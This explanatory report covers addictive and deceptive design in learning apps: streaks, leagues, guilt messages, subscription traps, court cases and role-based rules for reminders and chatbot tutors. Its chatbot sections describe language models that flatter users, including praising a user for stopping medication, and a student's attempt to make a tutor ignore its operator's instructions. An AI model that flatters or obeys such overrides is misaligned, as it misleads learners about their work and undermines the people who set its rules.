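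Patrick Grady of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, calls addictive design a "made-up category". In a statement from ITIF (2026), he argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that no clinical evidence shows such design features cause addiction, and that the Commission confuses addiction with engagement. He adds that if a feature is addictive whenever it leads to "excessive" use, books and television might be addictive too.

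Grady is right about the diagnosis, because the World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes gaming disorder but no equivalent for social media. Clinical addiction also means more than spending too long on a platform, and the experiments with limit tools did not test whether anyone's use had seriously damaged their work or relationships.

But a regulator can object, without a diagnosis, to a design that keeps people longer than they want. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song call use addictive when it is habit-forming and people have trouble controlling it, and researchers can test for both conditions. They could test the point about books in the same way, by offering keen readers a tool to limit next week's reading and seeing how many use it. If hardly anyone did, books would not count as addictive under this definition, however absorbing they were. "Overuse" is still the better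 word for what the experiments measured, because it doesn't suggest an illness.

Many health researchers use the term "problematic internet use". Healthcare in Europe's *Problematic internet use* (2026), which covers a University of Hertfordshire-led review in The Lancet Psychiatry, reports that such use may affect more than 10% of people worldwide. For adolescents, Wiesboeck, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite a World Health Organization figure of 11% across Europe. These figures are a good reason to take the problem seriously, but they come from symptom questionnaires, which can't show what caused the symptoms or how many people would have had them with a different ranking algorithm.

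*Addictive online design* (2026), a review by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published on 11 November, covers the business model behind addictive design, its common features, the psychology that makes them work, and the evidence on policy measures. Its summary uses cautious language about harm, referring to problematic use that "might result" from such design and to "potential risks" to wellbeing. The summary also lists gaps and points of debate among the subjects covered.

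The Joint Research Centre's caution fits the experimental record, in which effects on attention are better established than effects on health. It also deserves some weight because the Centre has no obvious motive to play down the harm. The Centre hosts a unit that gathers evidence for EU cases against large platforms, including cases about addictive design.

### What the courts have found

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had been negligent in the design or operation of their platforms, and that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in harming one young woman. Huamani and Ortutay's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reports that the jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days.

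The woman, Kaley, was 20 at the time of the trial. She testified that she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and was on social media "all day long" as a child, according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. Her lawyers concentrated on design features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, because American law generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post.

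The jury awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share is 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), which comes to $4.2 million. In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied the companies a new trial, and both appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). YouTube had argued at trial that it is not a social media platform, and both companies had objected that the evidence extended to content posted by others.

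The verdict is a limited finding about causation. In a Californian civil case, nine of twelve jurors must think a claim more likely true than not. A substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed more than trivially to the harm, but it need not be the only cause. Kaley said that social media had made existing struggles worse, and the jury could accept that without deciding that she would otherwise have been well.

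Average effects could not have settled Kaley's case either way. In the bell curve example, 11.6% of students need help after Facebook arrives, and 10% would have needed it anyway. If all we know about a student is that they need help, the chance that they need it because of Facebook is 1.6/11.6, or about 14%, which is far below "more likely than not". But the jury knew much more about Kaley. Her use was much heavier and began much earlier than the average student's, and a platform can also worsen the condition of someone who would have needed help anyway. The verdict is therefore compatible with small average effects and is not evidence that they are larger than the experiments found.

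The verdict also does not show which feature harmed Kaley, because the jury considered the products as she had used them, with ranking, autoplay, notifications and other features combined. A recommender system that worked differently might have harmed her just as much, or not at all.

Later cases add little evidence about causation, mostly because they have ended without a verdict. The second plaintiff in the Los Angeles litigation, a minor from Florida, settled with Google, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claim against Meta without payment days before jury selection. Legal observers quoted in the Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy not destiny* said such results are better evidence of tactics than of how thousands of other cases will end. Meta has since settled with 47 states. In late October 2026, Meta and Snap went to trial in another case,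 only the second with individual plaintiffs, according to Reuters' *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test of Youth Social Media Addiction* (2026).

New Mexico did get a verdict, one day before Kaley's. *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* (Lee, 2026) reports that jurors found Meta harmful to children's mental health and in breach of the state's consumer protection law, and awarded $375 million. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people, according to *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (Associated Press, 2026). The state's case concerned how Meta treated children in general, so the state didn't have to prove that Instagram caused any one child's illness.

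More than 1,600 school districts accused social media companies of harming pupils with addictive platforms. One of them, Breathitt County School District in Kentucky, settled in May 2026. Boninger (2026) criticises its agreement with Google in *Taken for a Googley Ride* because the agreement entrenches Google's products in the district's schools and releases the company from responsibility for possible future harms. She recommends that other districts refuse such terms. Schools can therefore be using a company's products in lessons while accusing it of harming pupils in their free time.

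### What carries over to learning platforms

The mechanism is the part of this evidence that applies most clearly to learning platforms. Twitter and Freadom both rank content by the response it is predicted to produce, and neither ranking accounts for whether the person will be glad of it later. The Twitter audit shows that such a system can please users slightly overall and still make poor choices in one category. On a learning platform, that category might be easy revision, which learners reliably finish but gain little from, and an average satisfaction score for the whole app wouldn't reveal the problem.

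Learning platforms also use reminders, as social media does. Kaley's lawyers named notifications among the features they said were meant to hook young users. But none of the experiments varied notifications alone, so they don't show how much harm a nightly reminder does.

Learning platforms also have many young users, for whom the evidence is thinnest. The randomised studies involved adults, and most students in the college study were at least 18. Children may have less self-control than adults and less say over which apps their school assigns, so it is reasonable to be more careful with them. However, the results from adults can't be used to work out how much more care is needed.

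The mental health results transfer poorly to learning platforms. Braghieri and colleagues traced the harm at colleges mainly to social comparison, and an app that shows a learner the next Spanish exercise gives them little chance to compare themselves with others. Leaderboards are an exception, though a weekly points table probably hurts less than photographs of a party the learner wasn't invited to. Harmful content is also a much smaller problem when the platform chooses from lessons and stories that its own staff have checked. A chatbot tutor is harder to check in advance because it writes new text for every learner.

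Social media companies that sell advertising have a direct reason to keep people on their platforms longer, because every extra minute has room for another advertisement. Duolingo earns most of its money from subscriptions and rewards its staff for growth in daily users, so it has more financial reason to bring people back every day than to keep them there for hours.

The amount of time involved also differs. In the experiment with limit tools, people spent well over two hours a day on the apps and browsers. If self-control problems accounted for 31% of that, they would be losing more than 40 minutes a day. The same share of a two-minute language lesson is 37 seconds. For a learner who does one lesson a day, the lost time is trivial, and any serious harm would have to come from the interruption, the worry about a streak, or the belief that two minutes is enough. Learners who compete for points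 every evening may lose far more time.

A learning platform could measure overuse among its own learners by copying that experiment. It would offer a random group a simple way to cap their practice time and reminders for the next week, then record how many people set a cap and how low. It would also have to test what the group learned, because some people would use the cap to avoid work they would later be glad to have done.

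## Dark patterns in learning products

An app's interface partly determines whether people can stop using it when they want to. In 2010 Harry Brignull, a British user-experience designer, began publishing examples of what he called dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer users into choices against their interests or intentions. Many of his examples came from shopping and travel sites. In "Sneak into Basket", a shop adds an item that the customer never selected. In "Confirmshaming", the button for saying no is worded to make people feel bad about pressing it, for example "No thanks, I don't care about my progress". Many researchers now write "deceptive design" or "manipulative design" instead, to avoid equating darkness with harm.

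### From money to attention

Brignull's patterns mostly make people lose money or private data. *Defining and Identifying Attention Capture Deceptive Designs in Digital Interfaces* (Monge Roffarello et al., 2023) points out that only one of his original 12, the disguised advertisement, was about time and attention. Based on a review of 43 papers, it defines attention-capture damaging patterns as recurring designs that exploit psychological weaknesses to capture attention. Users often lose track of their goals and their sense of time and control, and feel regret afterwards.

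The review found 11 common types.

| Pattern | How it works |
|---|---|
| Infinite scroll | New items load before the user reaches the end |
| Casino pull-to-refresh | A swipe reloads the feed, with unpredictable results |
| Neverending autoplay | The next video starts by itself |
| Guilty pleasure recommendations | The app suggests tempting items that the user would rather avoid |
| Disguised ads and recommendations | Advertising looks like ordinary content |
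| Recapture notifications | Alerts bring back someone who has left |
| Playing by appointment | The user must return at set times or lose something |
| Grinding | The user repeats a task many times to earn a reward |
| Attentional roach motel | Joining is easy, but leaving is hard |
| Time fog | The interface hides how much time has passed |
| Fake social notifications | Alerts imitate activity by other people |

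Some dark patterns deceive people, as a disguised advertisement does. Others seduce them, and a user can fall for a guilty pleasure recommendation even when they know what it is. The papers on these patterns mostly concern social media, video and games, but a learning product's daily streak closely resembles playing by appointment, where a game dictates when people must play.

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms*, grouped designs by strategy, because they expect strategies to outlast any particular button or menu. They posed as teenagers in the European Union and examined all 17 platforms that the European Commission then classed as very large, which means at least 45 million monthly users there. They found 63 kinds of design and 583 instances, with twice as many on social media platforms as on the others. The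 designs used four strategies:

- **Pressuring** creates an obligation to start using the product. A warning that a streak is about to end does this.
- **Enticing** offers pleasure, novelty or a reward, such as a treasure chest after a lesson.
- **Trapping** puts obstacles in the way of stopping, such as a cancellation page that is hard to find.
- **Lulling** removes decisions, so that people carry on without thinking. A next lesson that starts by itself is an example.

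These counts show how often a teenager would encounter such designs, but not how strongly each one affects behaviour. The Commission's list included no dedicated learning apps.

### What learners see

The same strategies appear in learning products. The table lists seven designs, the human tendency each relies on, and the metric it is most likely to raise.

| Design | What the learner sees | Tendency | Metric |
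|---|---|---|---|
| Streak | A count of days that resets after a missed one | Loss aversion: a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases | Days active |
| Paid streak repair | An offer to restore a lost streak for money | Loss aversion, and reluctance to waste past effort | Revenue, return after a missed day |
| Guilt message | A sad mascot or a reproachful reminder | Guilt, and reacting to characters as if they were people | Lessons after a reminder |
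| League | A weekly table with promotion and relegation | Comparison with others | Points, lessons per week |
| Endless next lesson | A prominent "continue" button or an automatic start | Inertia | Lessons per session |
| Hidden exit | Settings for pausing or leaving, several screens deep | Avoiding effort | Retention |
| Subscription trap | A free trial that becomes a paid plan and is hard to cancel | Forgetting, and putting off chores | Paying subscribers |

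Most of these designs also have harmless versions. A "continue" button isn't manipulative if the button for stopping is just as easy to find, and it is useful to learners who want a second lesson.

Duolingo has offered streak repairs to paying users. A repair restores the learner's count of consecutive days of practice but doesn't improve their Spanish. The count resets after a missed day because Duolingo chose that rule, so the company is charging users to undo a loss it created.

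Duolingo's guilt messages feature its green owl, Duo. The Decision Lab's *Streak Creep* describes notifications and emails that tell people who have stopped logging in, "You made Duo sad". Adults know that a cartoon owl can't be sad, but a six-year-old may not. In *Teaching or Manipulating?*, Castro and Valença (2025) criticise Duolingo for excessive notifications and emotionally charged visuals, but credit it with clear interfaces. Such a mixture makes it hard to judge an app as a whole.

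A league has no natural stopping point. Duolingo's leagues rank about 30 learners against each other for a week, then promote the highest scorers and demote the lowest. If all 30 double their points, they do more work but their ranks stay the same. The extra work would be welcome if it taught them something, but points can favour easy work. In a hypothetical example, an easy review earns 10 points in one minute and a hard lesson earns 16 in four. The review earns 10 points a minute and the lesson 4, so a learner trying to avoid relegation on Sunday night has an incentive to repeat what they already know.

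*Memdora* (2026) describes a flashcard app of the same name, with AI-written cards, that tries to avoid rewarding users just for opening it. Users earn credits to generate more cards by studying for five minutes without a break and by reviewing 100 cards in a day. But minutes and cards are still engagement metrics, and someone can flip through 100 familiar cards without much effort.

Researchers at Queensland University of Technology examined 20 popular free and paid apps for children aged 5 to 8 and found at least one deceptive pattern in 15 of them (QUT, 2026). Common patterns included advertisements that children had to watch to keep playing and cute characters that encouraged them towards paid content. Not all the apps were educational, but paid apps also used these designs, which matters to parents who buy a learning app to avoid them.

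### Exits and subscriptions

Designers call a service that is easy to join and hard to leave a "roach motel", after a trap for cockroaches. *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (Pandey, 2026) describes "forced continuity", in which a free trial turns into a paid subscription without the customer realising it.

The best-known case in education involves ABCmouse, a subscription learning program for young children. In 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission accused its maker, Age of Learning, of failing to tell parents clearly that memberships would renew automatically, and of making cancellation difficult after promising it would be easy. Age of Learning settled by agreeing to pay $10 million and change its practices, so no court ruled on the allegations. Commissioner Rohit Chopra issued a separate statement that described the company's methods as dark patterns.

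The complaint was about parents' money, and the lessons may have been good. A product can teach a child well and still use dark patterns on the parent who pays for it, so simplifying only the child's screens won't protect everyone.

An ordinary retention figure includes trapped subscribers along with satisfied ones. Suppose 1,000 people a month open the cancellation page, and all of them cancel. The company then adds three screens to the process, and 150 people give up partway. The dashboard now shows 150 more retained customers. The company could find out what happened by counting how many people opened the page and left without cancelling, then asking some of them why.

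Deceptive pricing also came up in a survey of 12 university students and 6 educators, reported in *Deceptive Pattern Analysis in Education Technology* (2025). Respondents associated it with massive open online courses. They trusted the learning management systems that universities use to run courses but found them inflexible, and they associated newer media platforms with algorithms that promote engagement. Their main concern about AI tools was academic integrity. The sample can help identify practices to investigate, but it is too small to establish how common they are. The difference between open courses and management systems makes sense because universities usually buy the management systems, so there is no reason to push students through a checkout page.

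### Families who use Duolingo

Kuo, Zhao and Scott (2026), in *The Evil Bird and the Right to Disconnect*, examined the emotional difficulty of leaving. In online interviews, they asked pairs of parents and children in North America about their daily use of Duolingo. They use the term "exit dark patterns" for designs that make it laborious or emotionally difficult to stop, pause or leave. In their account, children may keep using an app that no longer helps them learn much because it has become hard to quit.

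Goal drift happens when a learner's aim shifts from mastering the material to maintaining a number. A child who began Duolingo to talk to a grandmother in Spanish may end up choosing whatever lesson saves the streak fastest. This is a version of Goodhart's law in which the learner adopts the company's proxy as a personal goal. It can happen without anyone deceiving the child, who may be proud of the streak.

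Gamified obligation is the guilt or disappointment that learners feel about leaving a learning app. It could explain why a child keeps practising after goal drift has removed the original reason. But some disappointment is normal when people give up something they have worked at. A child may also feel guilty about leaving a football team, and few people would call the team a dark pattern. These feelings are more troubling when the app produces them deliberately, or when they keep the child doing lessons that are no longer useful.

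Interviews are good for finding problems that usage logs miss, since a log records a lesson the same way whether the child felt guilty or happy. But interviews can't show how many children feel guilty. The study had no comparison group of children learning without streaks, so it can't separate the app's influence from a child's temperament or a parent's expectations. It covered one app on one continent, and children may say different things when a parent takes part.

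In a larger study, researchers could ask learners for their goals when they sign up and again six months later. They could also check usage logs for likely signs of goal drift, such as a rising share of days on which a learner does one short lesson on old material just before midnight. If they turned off the streak display for a random group, they could test whether the display causes the drift.

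### Flattery and padding in chatbot tutors

A chatbot can steer people through its wording alone. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) identified 11 kinds of dark pattern in conversations with language models. Two are especially relevant to tutoring. Excessive flattery is exaggerated praise the user hasn't earned. Interaction padding needlessly lengthens a conversation with wordy answers or too many follow-up questions.

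Researchers interviewed 34 adults aged 18 to 29 who regularly used chatbots to find out whether people notice dark patterns in chatbot replies. For each of the 11 patterns, participants read a short scenario and two replies to the same question, one with the pattern and one without. The interviewer asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

| Pattern | Participants who noticed it, out of 34 |
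|---|---|
| Simulated emotional or sexual intimacy | 31 |
| Promotion of particular brands | 31 |
| Simulated authority, such as posing as a counsellor | 29 |
| Padding | 19 |
| Flattery | 17 |

The sample is so small that the true rate for flattery could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. The gap between flattery and brand promotion is too wide to be chance, but each pattern appeared in only one scenario, and a cruder compliment might have been easier to spot.

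Participants often missed a dark pattern because it looked like normal chatbot behaviour. They expected an assistant to be polite and agreeable, so praise did not make them suspicious. When a chatbot in another scenario praised a user for stopping prescribed medication, one participant found the reply "heart-warming". Others missed patterns because they were concentrating on the task or trusted the AI more than their own judgement. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly were not clearly better at noticing the patterns, which casts doubt on whether AI literacy lessons alone would solve the problem.

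People probably recognise manipulation less often in ordinary use. The participants had a neutral reply to compare with the manipulative one, and the interviewer had asked them to look for manipulation. A student at home has neither advantage. Longer use could help, because someone who hears that every essay is brilliant may eventually stop believing it. The study included no children, so it can't show how a ten-year-old would respond to the same praise.

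Flattery does particular damage in education because students also use praise to judge their work. A student who hears that a weak essay is excellent has no reason to revise it. Padding a conversation with follow-up questions is harder to judge, since good tutors ask them too. A follow-up question is padding only if the student has already shown that they understand the point, but a tutor measured by message counts gets the same credit either way.

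General-purpose chatbots have attracted similar criticism. The 5Rights Foundation, a British charity that campaigns for children's rights online, analysed nine products, including TikTok, ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Monopoly Go!. It found that designs social media companies use to hook children also appear in games and AI apps (Murphy, 2026, *Social media's 'harmful' designs to hook children also found in online games*). Many children do homework with ChatGPT or Gemini, so this affects learning even though neither is mainly a tutor. But 5Rights campaigns for stricter rules, and inspecting designs doesn't measure their effects on children.

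### Dark patterns that nobody designed

Brignull had in mind designers who set out to trick people. An optimiser can produce the same result without intending to if its available options differ in how much they pressure people, more pressure raises the reward, and the reward doesn't account for the harm.

Take two reminders, again with invented numbers. Out of a million recipients, a friendly one brings back 100,000 people and a guilt-inducing one brings back 105,000. The guilt-inducing reminder also spoils the evening for 50,000 others, who don't open the app. A reward that counts only lessons gives the second reminder a lead of 5,000, so the bandit algorithm sends it more often. Now suppose the formula were

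reward = lessons − c × spoiled evenings,

where *c* is the weight on a spoiled evening. The friendly reminder would win whenever *c* exceeded 0.1, that is, if avoiding ten spoiled evenings mattered more than gaining one lesson. Most people would probably accept that exchange, especially when the lesson lasts two minutes. The difficulty is that the platform logs lessons automatically, but learns about spoiled evenings only if it asks.

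A reminder may also turn into a guilt message in steps too small for anyone to object to. A team might test "We miss you" against "Time to practise" and keep whichever performs better. It then tests adding a sad owl, and later an owl in tears. Each version is only slightly more reproachful than the last, and each passes its test. If a language model writes the variants, staff may not read the winning message before it goes out. Even a courtesy can become a guilt message, as happened with Duolingo's notice that it would stop sending reminders.

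Chatbots can learn to flatter in a similar way. In one common training method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot then learns to give answers that the second model rates highly. Shi and colleagues explain that this process often favours answers that seem helpful, which can lead to frequent, exaggerated praise. If students slightly prefer a tutor that admires their work, training can strengthen the tutor's tendency to praise, even though nobody asked for flattery.

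Definitions that require a designer to intend the manipulation would exclude all these cases. Shi and colleagues therefore include patterns that emerge from training, and judge them by their effect on users. This protects learners better, because a guilt-inducing reminder feels the same whoever or whatever selected it. Intention still matters for blame, since a company that knowingly keeps sending a manipulative message is more culpable than one that mistakenly sent it without knowing why it worked.

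### Where persuasion ends

Teachers also steer learners when they praise effort, set deadlines and put the interesting example first, and good teaching requires some influence of this kind. Good and bad influence can work through the same psychological mechanism. Monge Roffarello and colleagues note that nudges towards healthier eating use the same predictable biases as designs that capture attention, but in the person's interest.

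Honesty is not enough to protect users either, because features such as streaks can work without deceiving anyone. A report by the University of Toronto's Future of Law Lab (2022) warns that gamification, the use of game elements such as points and levels, can exert considerable control over people's choices without the coercion or deception that law traditionally looks for. One of its examples is a trading app that leads people to trade stocks. Someone who complained about Duolingo's widget to Deceptive Patterns (2024), a website that collects examples from the public, did not accuse the company of deception but felt uneasy about the idea that addiction is acceptable if people are learning.

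Critics can also define dark patterns too broadly. The 5Rights Foundation's *Disrupted Childhood* (2023) lists "dark patterns" and "reward loops" among the names for persuasive design strategies that serve the attention economy. The motive behind such a strategy is worth questioning, but a reward loop that gets a child to practise multiplication may do some good, even if the company also profits.

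A streak can even be a commitment device, an arrangement people use to hold themselves to a plan they might later abandon. Chen and colleagues mention teenagers who give friends the passwords to their own accounts so that they can't get back in. A learner can similarly use a streak to keep practising. In the two-selves model, the reflective self sets up the streak because it expects the impulsive self to prefer television. A ban on all streaks would frustrate the intentions of learners who use them this way.

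Four criteria help to tell the cases apart:

- **Disclosure.** The learner knows what the feature is for and what the company gains from it, and it still works.
- **Ease of exit.** Declining, pausing or stopping takes about as little effort as starting, and doesn't destroy what the learner has earned.
- **Endorsement on reflection.** In a calm moment, away from the prompt, the learner wants to keep the feature.
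- **Benefit to the learner.** The feature improves learning or something else the learner cares about, compared with a version that lacks it.

No single test is enough. People may endorse flattery because they enjoy it, and learners often prefer the kind of practice that teaches them less, so endorsement needs support from evidence of benefit. If benefit were the only test, it would justify almost any pressure on adults for their own good. School itself fails the test of easy exit, so software that schools assign should need more evidence of benefit. With young children, a parent's approval can help but isn't enough, because a parent may love a streak that the child has come to dread. An "agree" button can also fail all four tests, so a learner's consent is weak evidence if the platform obtained it through the same tricks.

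With a paid streak repair, an app might offer to restore a learner's 120-day streak for a few dollars after they miss a day on a school trip. The offer does reasonably well on disclosure if the price is clear, but badly on ease of exit, because declining erases the streak even though it takes only one tap. The platform could avoid this by also showing the total number of days practised, which would still be 120.

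A learner's decision to pay to restore a lost streak is poor evidence of what they would want on reflection, because the offer appears just after the loss, when the wish to undo it is strongest. The company could ask buyers a month later whether they were glad they paid. It could also ask learners at the start of a streak whether they wanted the option.

The strongest argument for streak repair is that people who lose a long streak may give up entirely, and some of them would have gone on to learn a great deal. Even if so, a free repair would prevent the same loss, so the argument doesn't justify charging for it. A defender of the charge could reply that a commitment device needs a penalty, and that a streak people can restore for free won't motivate them to study. Some adults do want to risk money on their plans, but they could choose the amount before the streak begins and name a charity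 to receive it, so that the platform would earn nothing when they missed a day.

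## Rules that depend on the user's role

A role-conditioned rule makes what the system may do depend on who is using it. For example, a platform can reasonably let an adult decide whether to pay to restore a lost streak, even if that may be a waste of money, but making the same offer to a nine-year-old is much harder to defend.

### Choosing among allowed actions

An unrestricted system picks the action with the highest predicted reward. A role-conditioned rule shortens the list first, so that the system must

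choose the action *a* in A(r, c) with the highest R(a).

R(a) is the predicted reward, *r* is the user's role, and *c* is the context, such as the hour or whether a school assigned the product. A(r, c) is the set of actions the rule allows for that role and context. The reward function stays the same, so a company can adopt such a rule without first finding a better measure of learning.

Suppose a language app sends learners one of four reminders each evening and predicts what share of them will complete a lesson. Teachers get versions about their class, and the app predicts what share of them will set the next lesson.

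| Message | Child learner | Adult learner | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: "Time for Spanish" | 10.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Review: "Six words are due for review" | 11.0% | 10.5% | 24.0% |
| League: "Someone has overtaken you" | 12.5% | 11.0% | 21.0% |
| Last chance: "Your streak ends in two hours" | 14.0% | 12.0% | 22.0% |

The company then adopts three rules. Children never get League or Last chance, because League compares them with others and Last chance threatens a loss late in the evening. Adults get Last chance only if they have asked for it. Teachers get only Plain and Review, because a contest between classes is a poor reason to set homework.

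Without the rules, the app sends "Last chance" to every child and adult, and "Review" to every teacher. With the rules, children get "Review", which lowers completion by 3 percentage points. Adults who haven't asked for "Last chance" get "League", which lowers it by 1 point. Teachers still get "Review", so their rule doesn't change completion.

If the app has 200,000 children, 780,000 adults and 20,000 teachers, and a quarter of the adults have asked for Last chance, the number of responses an evening falls by 11,850 (9.4%), from 126,400 to 114,550. About half of the lost responses would have come from children.

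The loss from the rule looks different if some learners would have practised anyway. If 8% of children do a lesson with no reminder, Last chance raises that share by 6 percentage points and Review raises it by 3. The rule then reduces children's completed lessons by 21% but halves the number of lessons the reminder adds.

These figures measure the company's loss, but the children may not lose anything. If Last chance mostly prompts a quick lesson on old words, worth 1 unit of learning, and Review prompts one worth 2, every 100 children gain a total of 14 units from Last chance and 22 from Review.

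### Penalties and averages

A company could discourage a message without forbidding it, by subtracting a penalty from its score:

R(a) − k × H(a),

where H(a) is 1 for a message that applies pressure and 0 for any other, and *k* is the size of the penalty. With *k* at 0.04, Last chance scores 0.10 for a child and Review scores 0.11, so the system picks Review, just as it would under a ban. But suppose a designer adds a crying owl to Last chance and its completion rate rises to 15.5%. It now scores 0.115 and the system sends it to children. A penalty gives way to whatever gets the strongest response, and those messages may be the most manipulative ones.

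Another approach limits the average. The company maximises the average reward on the condition that the average of H stays at or below a budget *B*. When each action also affects the learner's later state, such as whether they have turned reminders off, computer scientists call the problem a constrained Markov decision process. A common way to solve it uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which is a penalty that adjusts itself. The system maximises R(a) − λH(a), and after each batch of messages it updates

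λ ← max(0, λ + η(H̄ − B)),

where H̄ is the average it has just observed and η is a small step size. If the system sends too many pressuring messages, the penalty rises until it sends fewer. With an ordinary penalty the company sets the price of pressure and finds out how much it gets. Here it sets the amount, and the algorithm finds the price.

A cap on the average across all users can still leave one group under most of the pressure. Suppose the app has no role rules but caps Last chance at 5% of reminders, or 50,000 an evening. Sending Last chance instead of League gains 1.5 points with a child and 1 point with an adult, so the algorithm uses the whole allowance on children, and λ settles at 0.015. One child in four gets the message that night and no adult does, even though the company meets its cap exactly. The company may also exceed the cap for a while before λ settles. Separate caps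 for each role would prevent this concentration, and a cap of zero for children is the same as the hard limit.

Under the hard limit, no child ever gets a forbidden message, however well it works, provided the platform knows that the user is a child and has labelled the message correctly. The limit doesn't control the total effect of permitted messages, so seven Review reminders a day would comply. A company can fix that by including in the context how many reminders the user has already received that week, and removing all reminders from the list after, say, the third.

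### Adding the rule to a bandit

The bandit algorithm that chooses Duolingo's reminders already checks which messages are eligible before it scores them, so a rule based on the user's role needs only one more eligibility condition. The softmax divides the probability among eligible messages only, so an ineligible message has zero probability of being chosen.

Lowering the score of an unwanted message doesn't have the same effect. If its score is 0.10 below that of the only alternative and the temperature τ is 0.02, the softmax still picks it with probability 1 / (1 + e⁵), or about 0.7%. Among 200,000 children, roughly 1,300 would receive it each night.

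Eligibility rules also fit Yancey and Settles's scoring method, which compares learners who got a message with others who could have got it. If children can't get Last chance, they drop out of both groups and don't distort its score for adults. However, the platform then collects no new data on how children respond to a forbidden message, so the company would need a separate study to find out whether the ban was a mistake.

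### Finding out who the user is

School rosters are usually the best evidence of a user's role. A school gives the platform a list of its pupils and staff, often through a shared login, so the platform doesn't have to ask the child anything. OneRoster, a widely used format for these lists, has fields for the user's role, such as student, teacher or parent, and for a pupil's grade. But a roster covers only accounts that the school creates, and a pupil who downloads the same app at home may sign up as an adult.

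Declared age is the easiest evidence to collect and the easiest to fake, and children have more reason to lie about it when the child version lacks features their friends use. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, reports that in April 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found Meta in breach of EU law for failing to assess and reduce the risk of under-13s getting onto Instagram and Facebook.

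Age assurance covers methods that go further than asking users their age. A platform may verify age from an identity document, estimate it from a face, or infer it from account records and behaviour. Under the EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, social networks and video-sharing services would have to establish which account holders are under 15. They could skip the check for existing accounts if they were already highly certain. According to Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, the Commission's examples of suitable evidence are the account's opening date and stored credit card details. A stored card would be weak evidence on a learning app, because parents often pay for a child's subscription.

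Even a fairly accurate age check makes many mistakes. If a fifth of users are children and the check classifies 90% of each group correctly, then among 1,000 users it will class 20 of the 200 children as adults and 80 of the 800 adults as children.

What a platform should do about an uncertain role depends on which mistake is worse. Let *q* be the probability that the user is a child, *h* the harm of giving a child the adult version, and *g* the loss from giving an adult the child version. The child's rules do less damage when

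q > g / (g + h).

If giving a child the adult rules is nine times as bad as giving an adult the child rules, the threshold is 10%. A user who skips the age check has a 20% chance of being a child and should get the child rules. A user whom the check classifies as an adult has a 2.7% chance (20 out of 740) and should get the adult rules. If a design harms a child 99 times as much as its absence harms an adult, the threshold falls to 1%, so even users classified as adults should not see it.

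Two recent EU proposals treat users of unknown age in opposite ways. Galissaire explains that the KIDS Act's design duties would apply unless the provider had established that the user was over 18. The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026 to update consumer law, would restrict some advertising and pricing only when a trader knew "with reasonable certainty" that the customer was a minor. Traders would not have to process extra personal data to determine a customer's age, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

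When people share a device, the platform may know who owns the account but not who is using the device. It can offer a profile for each person and ask who is practising, or apply the strictest rules that any known user of the account needs. One person can also have several roles. A teacher who sets Spanish homework at noon and practises Italian in the evening is an adult learner during the evening session, so the platform should assign a role for each session.

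When a child poses as an adult, the false role sometimes suits the company as well as the child. Under a 2025 draft of EU guidance, *Article 28 DSA Guidelines for Public Consultation*, a provider that declares its platform closed to minors but does nothing effective to keep them out can't claim to be exempt from the duty to protect them. A learning platform could also reduce children's incentive to lie by giving child accounts the same courses and removing only the engagement pressure.

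### Chatbot tutors

A chatbot tutor writes a new reply every time, so a company can't control it by deleting bad messages from a fixed list. Most of its rules are therefore written instructions. The model's developer publishes a policy on how the model should behave. The operator, the business or school that builds a product on the model, adds standing instructions that students normally don't see.

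In an example from OpenAI's policy, the Model Spec, an operator has told the model to tutor ninth-graders in mathematics without giving away the full solution, and a student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep guiding the student step by step, because the operator's instructions outrank the student's. Under principles OpenAI added in December 2025, the model should put the safety of users aged 13 to 17 ahead of other goals and encourage them to seek support from people offline. OpenAI also predicts users' ages from signals such as the times of day when they are active, and gives them the under-18 version when it is unsure.

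Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, leaves more to the model's judgement. Anthropic requires users of its own app to be adults but accepts that children may reach Claude through other companies' products. It wants Claude to adapt when there are signs that a user is a minor, but not to assume this from inconclusive evidence. Operators can restrict what Claude does, but they may not use it to manipulate users against their interests, for example through false urgency, so a tutor built on Claude should not invent a deadline to keep a child practising.

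Anthropic also wants Claude to be more careful with instructions that loosen its defaults than with ones that tighten them. This is sensible for claims about roles, because a pupil who writes "I'm the teacher, show me the answer key" has an obvious reason to lie. An operator can identify roles more reliably by using the school login and ignoring what pupils type about their role.

Written rules are a weaker guarantee than deleting an action, because language models don't always follow instructions. If 1,000 pupils get 40 replies each a week and the tutor breaks a rule in 0.5% of them, that is 200 breaches a week. The operator can put some limits in ordinary code instead, such as closing the chat at 9 pm or capping session length.

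Parents can't be relied on to notice problems. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 970 French children and teenagers, in which 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly. Parents estimated 26%. Among the children of that age who used it, 14% said they confided in it, so a child may be confiding in a chatbot that the family thinks of as a homework helper.

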